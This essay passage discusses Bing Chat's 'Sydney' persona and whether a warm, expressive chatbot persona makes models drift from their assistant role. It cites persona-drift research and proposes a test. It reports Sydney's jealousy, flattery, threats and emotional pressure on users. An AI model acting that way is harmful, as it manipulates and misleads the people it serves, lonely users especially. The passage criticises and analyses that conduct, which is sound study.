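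Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, concluded from the users who wanted Sydney back that people's preferences conflict. He had good reason to think so, since the conversation that kept Roose awake made the writer in UnHerd want to comfort the chatbot. No single manner would have suited them both, which is a good argument for letting users choose.

It is a weaker argument for giving people everything they enjoy, because those who most like an expressive chatbot would probably find its demands hardest to ignore. A company can let its chatbot joke, give opinions and even pretend to have feelings without letting it tell a user that his marriage is loveless.

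Microsoft meant to restore some of the fun. When the CBS News interviewer complained that Bing Chat was no longer enjoyable, Smith said it would be "very fun again", and compared the company to a driver who slows down at a new challenge, adds safety features and then speeds up.

### Whether an expressive persona is less stable

Smith's plan depends on whether a developer can keep a chatbot's lively persona without getting threats and declarations of love. This would be difficult if expressiveness itself made a chatbot abandon the character its developer gave it.

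Lu and colleagues compared topics of conversation, not more and less expressive personas, so their experiment did not directly test that worry. The results may seem to support it because conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI drew models out of their assistant role, and an expressive persona invites such conversations.

When the same researchers directly pushed the models' internal activity far from the assistant end of their scale, the models often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. Some of Sydney's drama may therefore have been a result of leaving the assistant role rather than the cause.

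*ContextEcho* also recorded drift in programming sessions, which shows that a model can become unstable even when the subject isn't emotional. A distinctive manner can be fairly stable, as Claude Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation was in Ko and Geiping's debates, though that habit is very different from jealousy.

None of these experiments varied expressiveness alone. A researcher could do so by giving one model two system prompts, one warm and joking and the other neutral, and having simulated users follow the same 1,000 scripts with each. The warm version would show more emotion from the start because its prompt asks for it, so the researcher would compare how often each version later insulted or pressured the user. If the rates were similar, a developer could keep the warmth at little risk.

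Until someone runs such a test, the most plausible link is indirect. A warm persona encourages people to talk about personal matters, and models tend to leave their role in personal conversations. If so, the developer could strengthen the role instead of removing the warmth, much as Lu and colleagues did by limiting the models' internal activity. But their ability tests do not measure whether a chatbot is pleasant to talk to, so the limit might also have removed some of what users enjoy.

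### Where Microsoft drew the line

In August 2023, Sarah Bird of Microsoft's responsible AI team still treated when humanlike behaviour is "crossing the line" as an open question. She told CTech that once the company had settled the boundaries, it would also have to get the system to stay within them.

Microsoft's leaders had not always seen a need to limit humanlike behavior. CTech reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had said Bing Chat showed humanlike patterns because it was more aligned with human values. Sydney is a good counterexample, because its jealousy, flattery and threats were humanlike but not what people want from a search assistant.

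There is probably no single line between acceptable and unacceptable expressiveness, because the five problems need different treatment. Displayed emotion is often harmless, and some users enjoy it. Claiming an inner life can be harmless as an obvious joke, like Tay's joke about cookies, but misleading in a private conversation with someone who is lonely. Emotional pressure on users is hard to defend in any setting.

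Microsoft's more recent position is that AI can have a warm manner but should not claim to have an inner life. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that companies should build AI for people, not AI that seems to be a person. Two months later, Microsoft gave Copilot an optional animated face that reacts to what users say.
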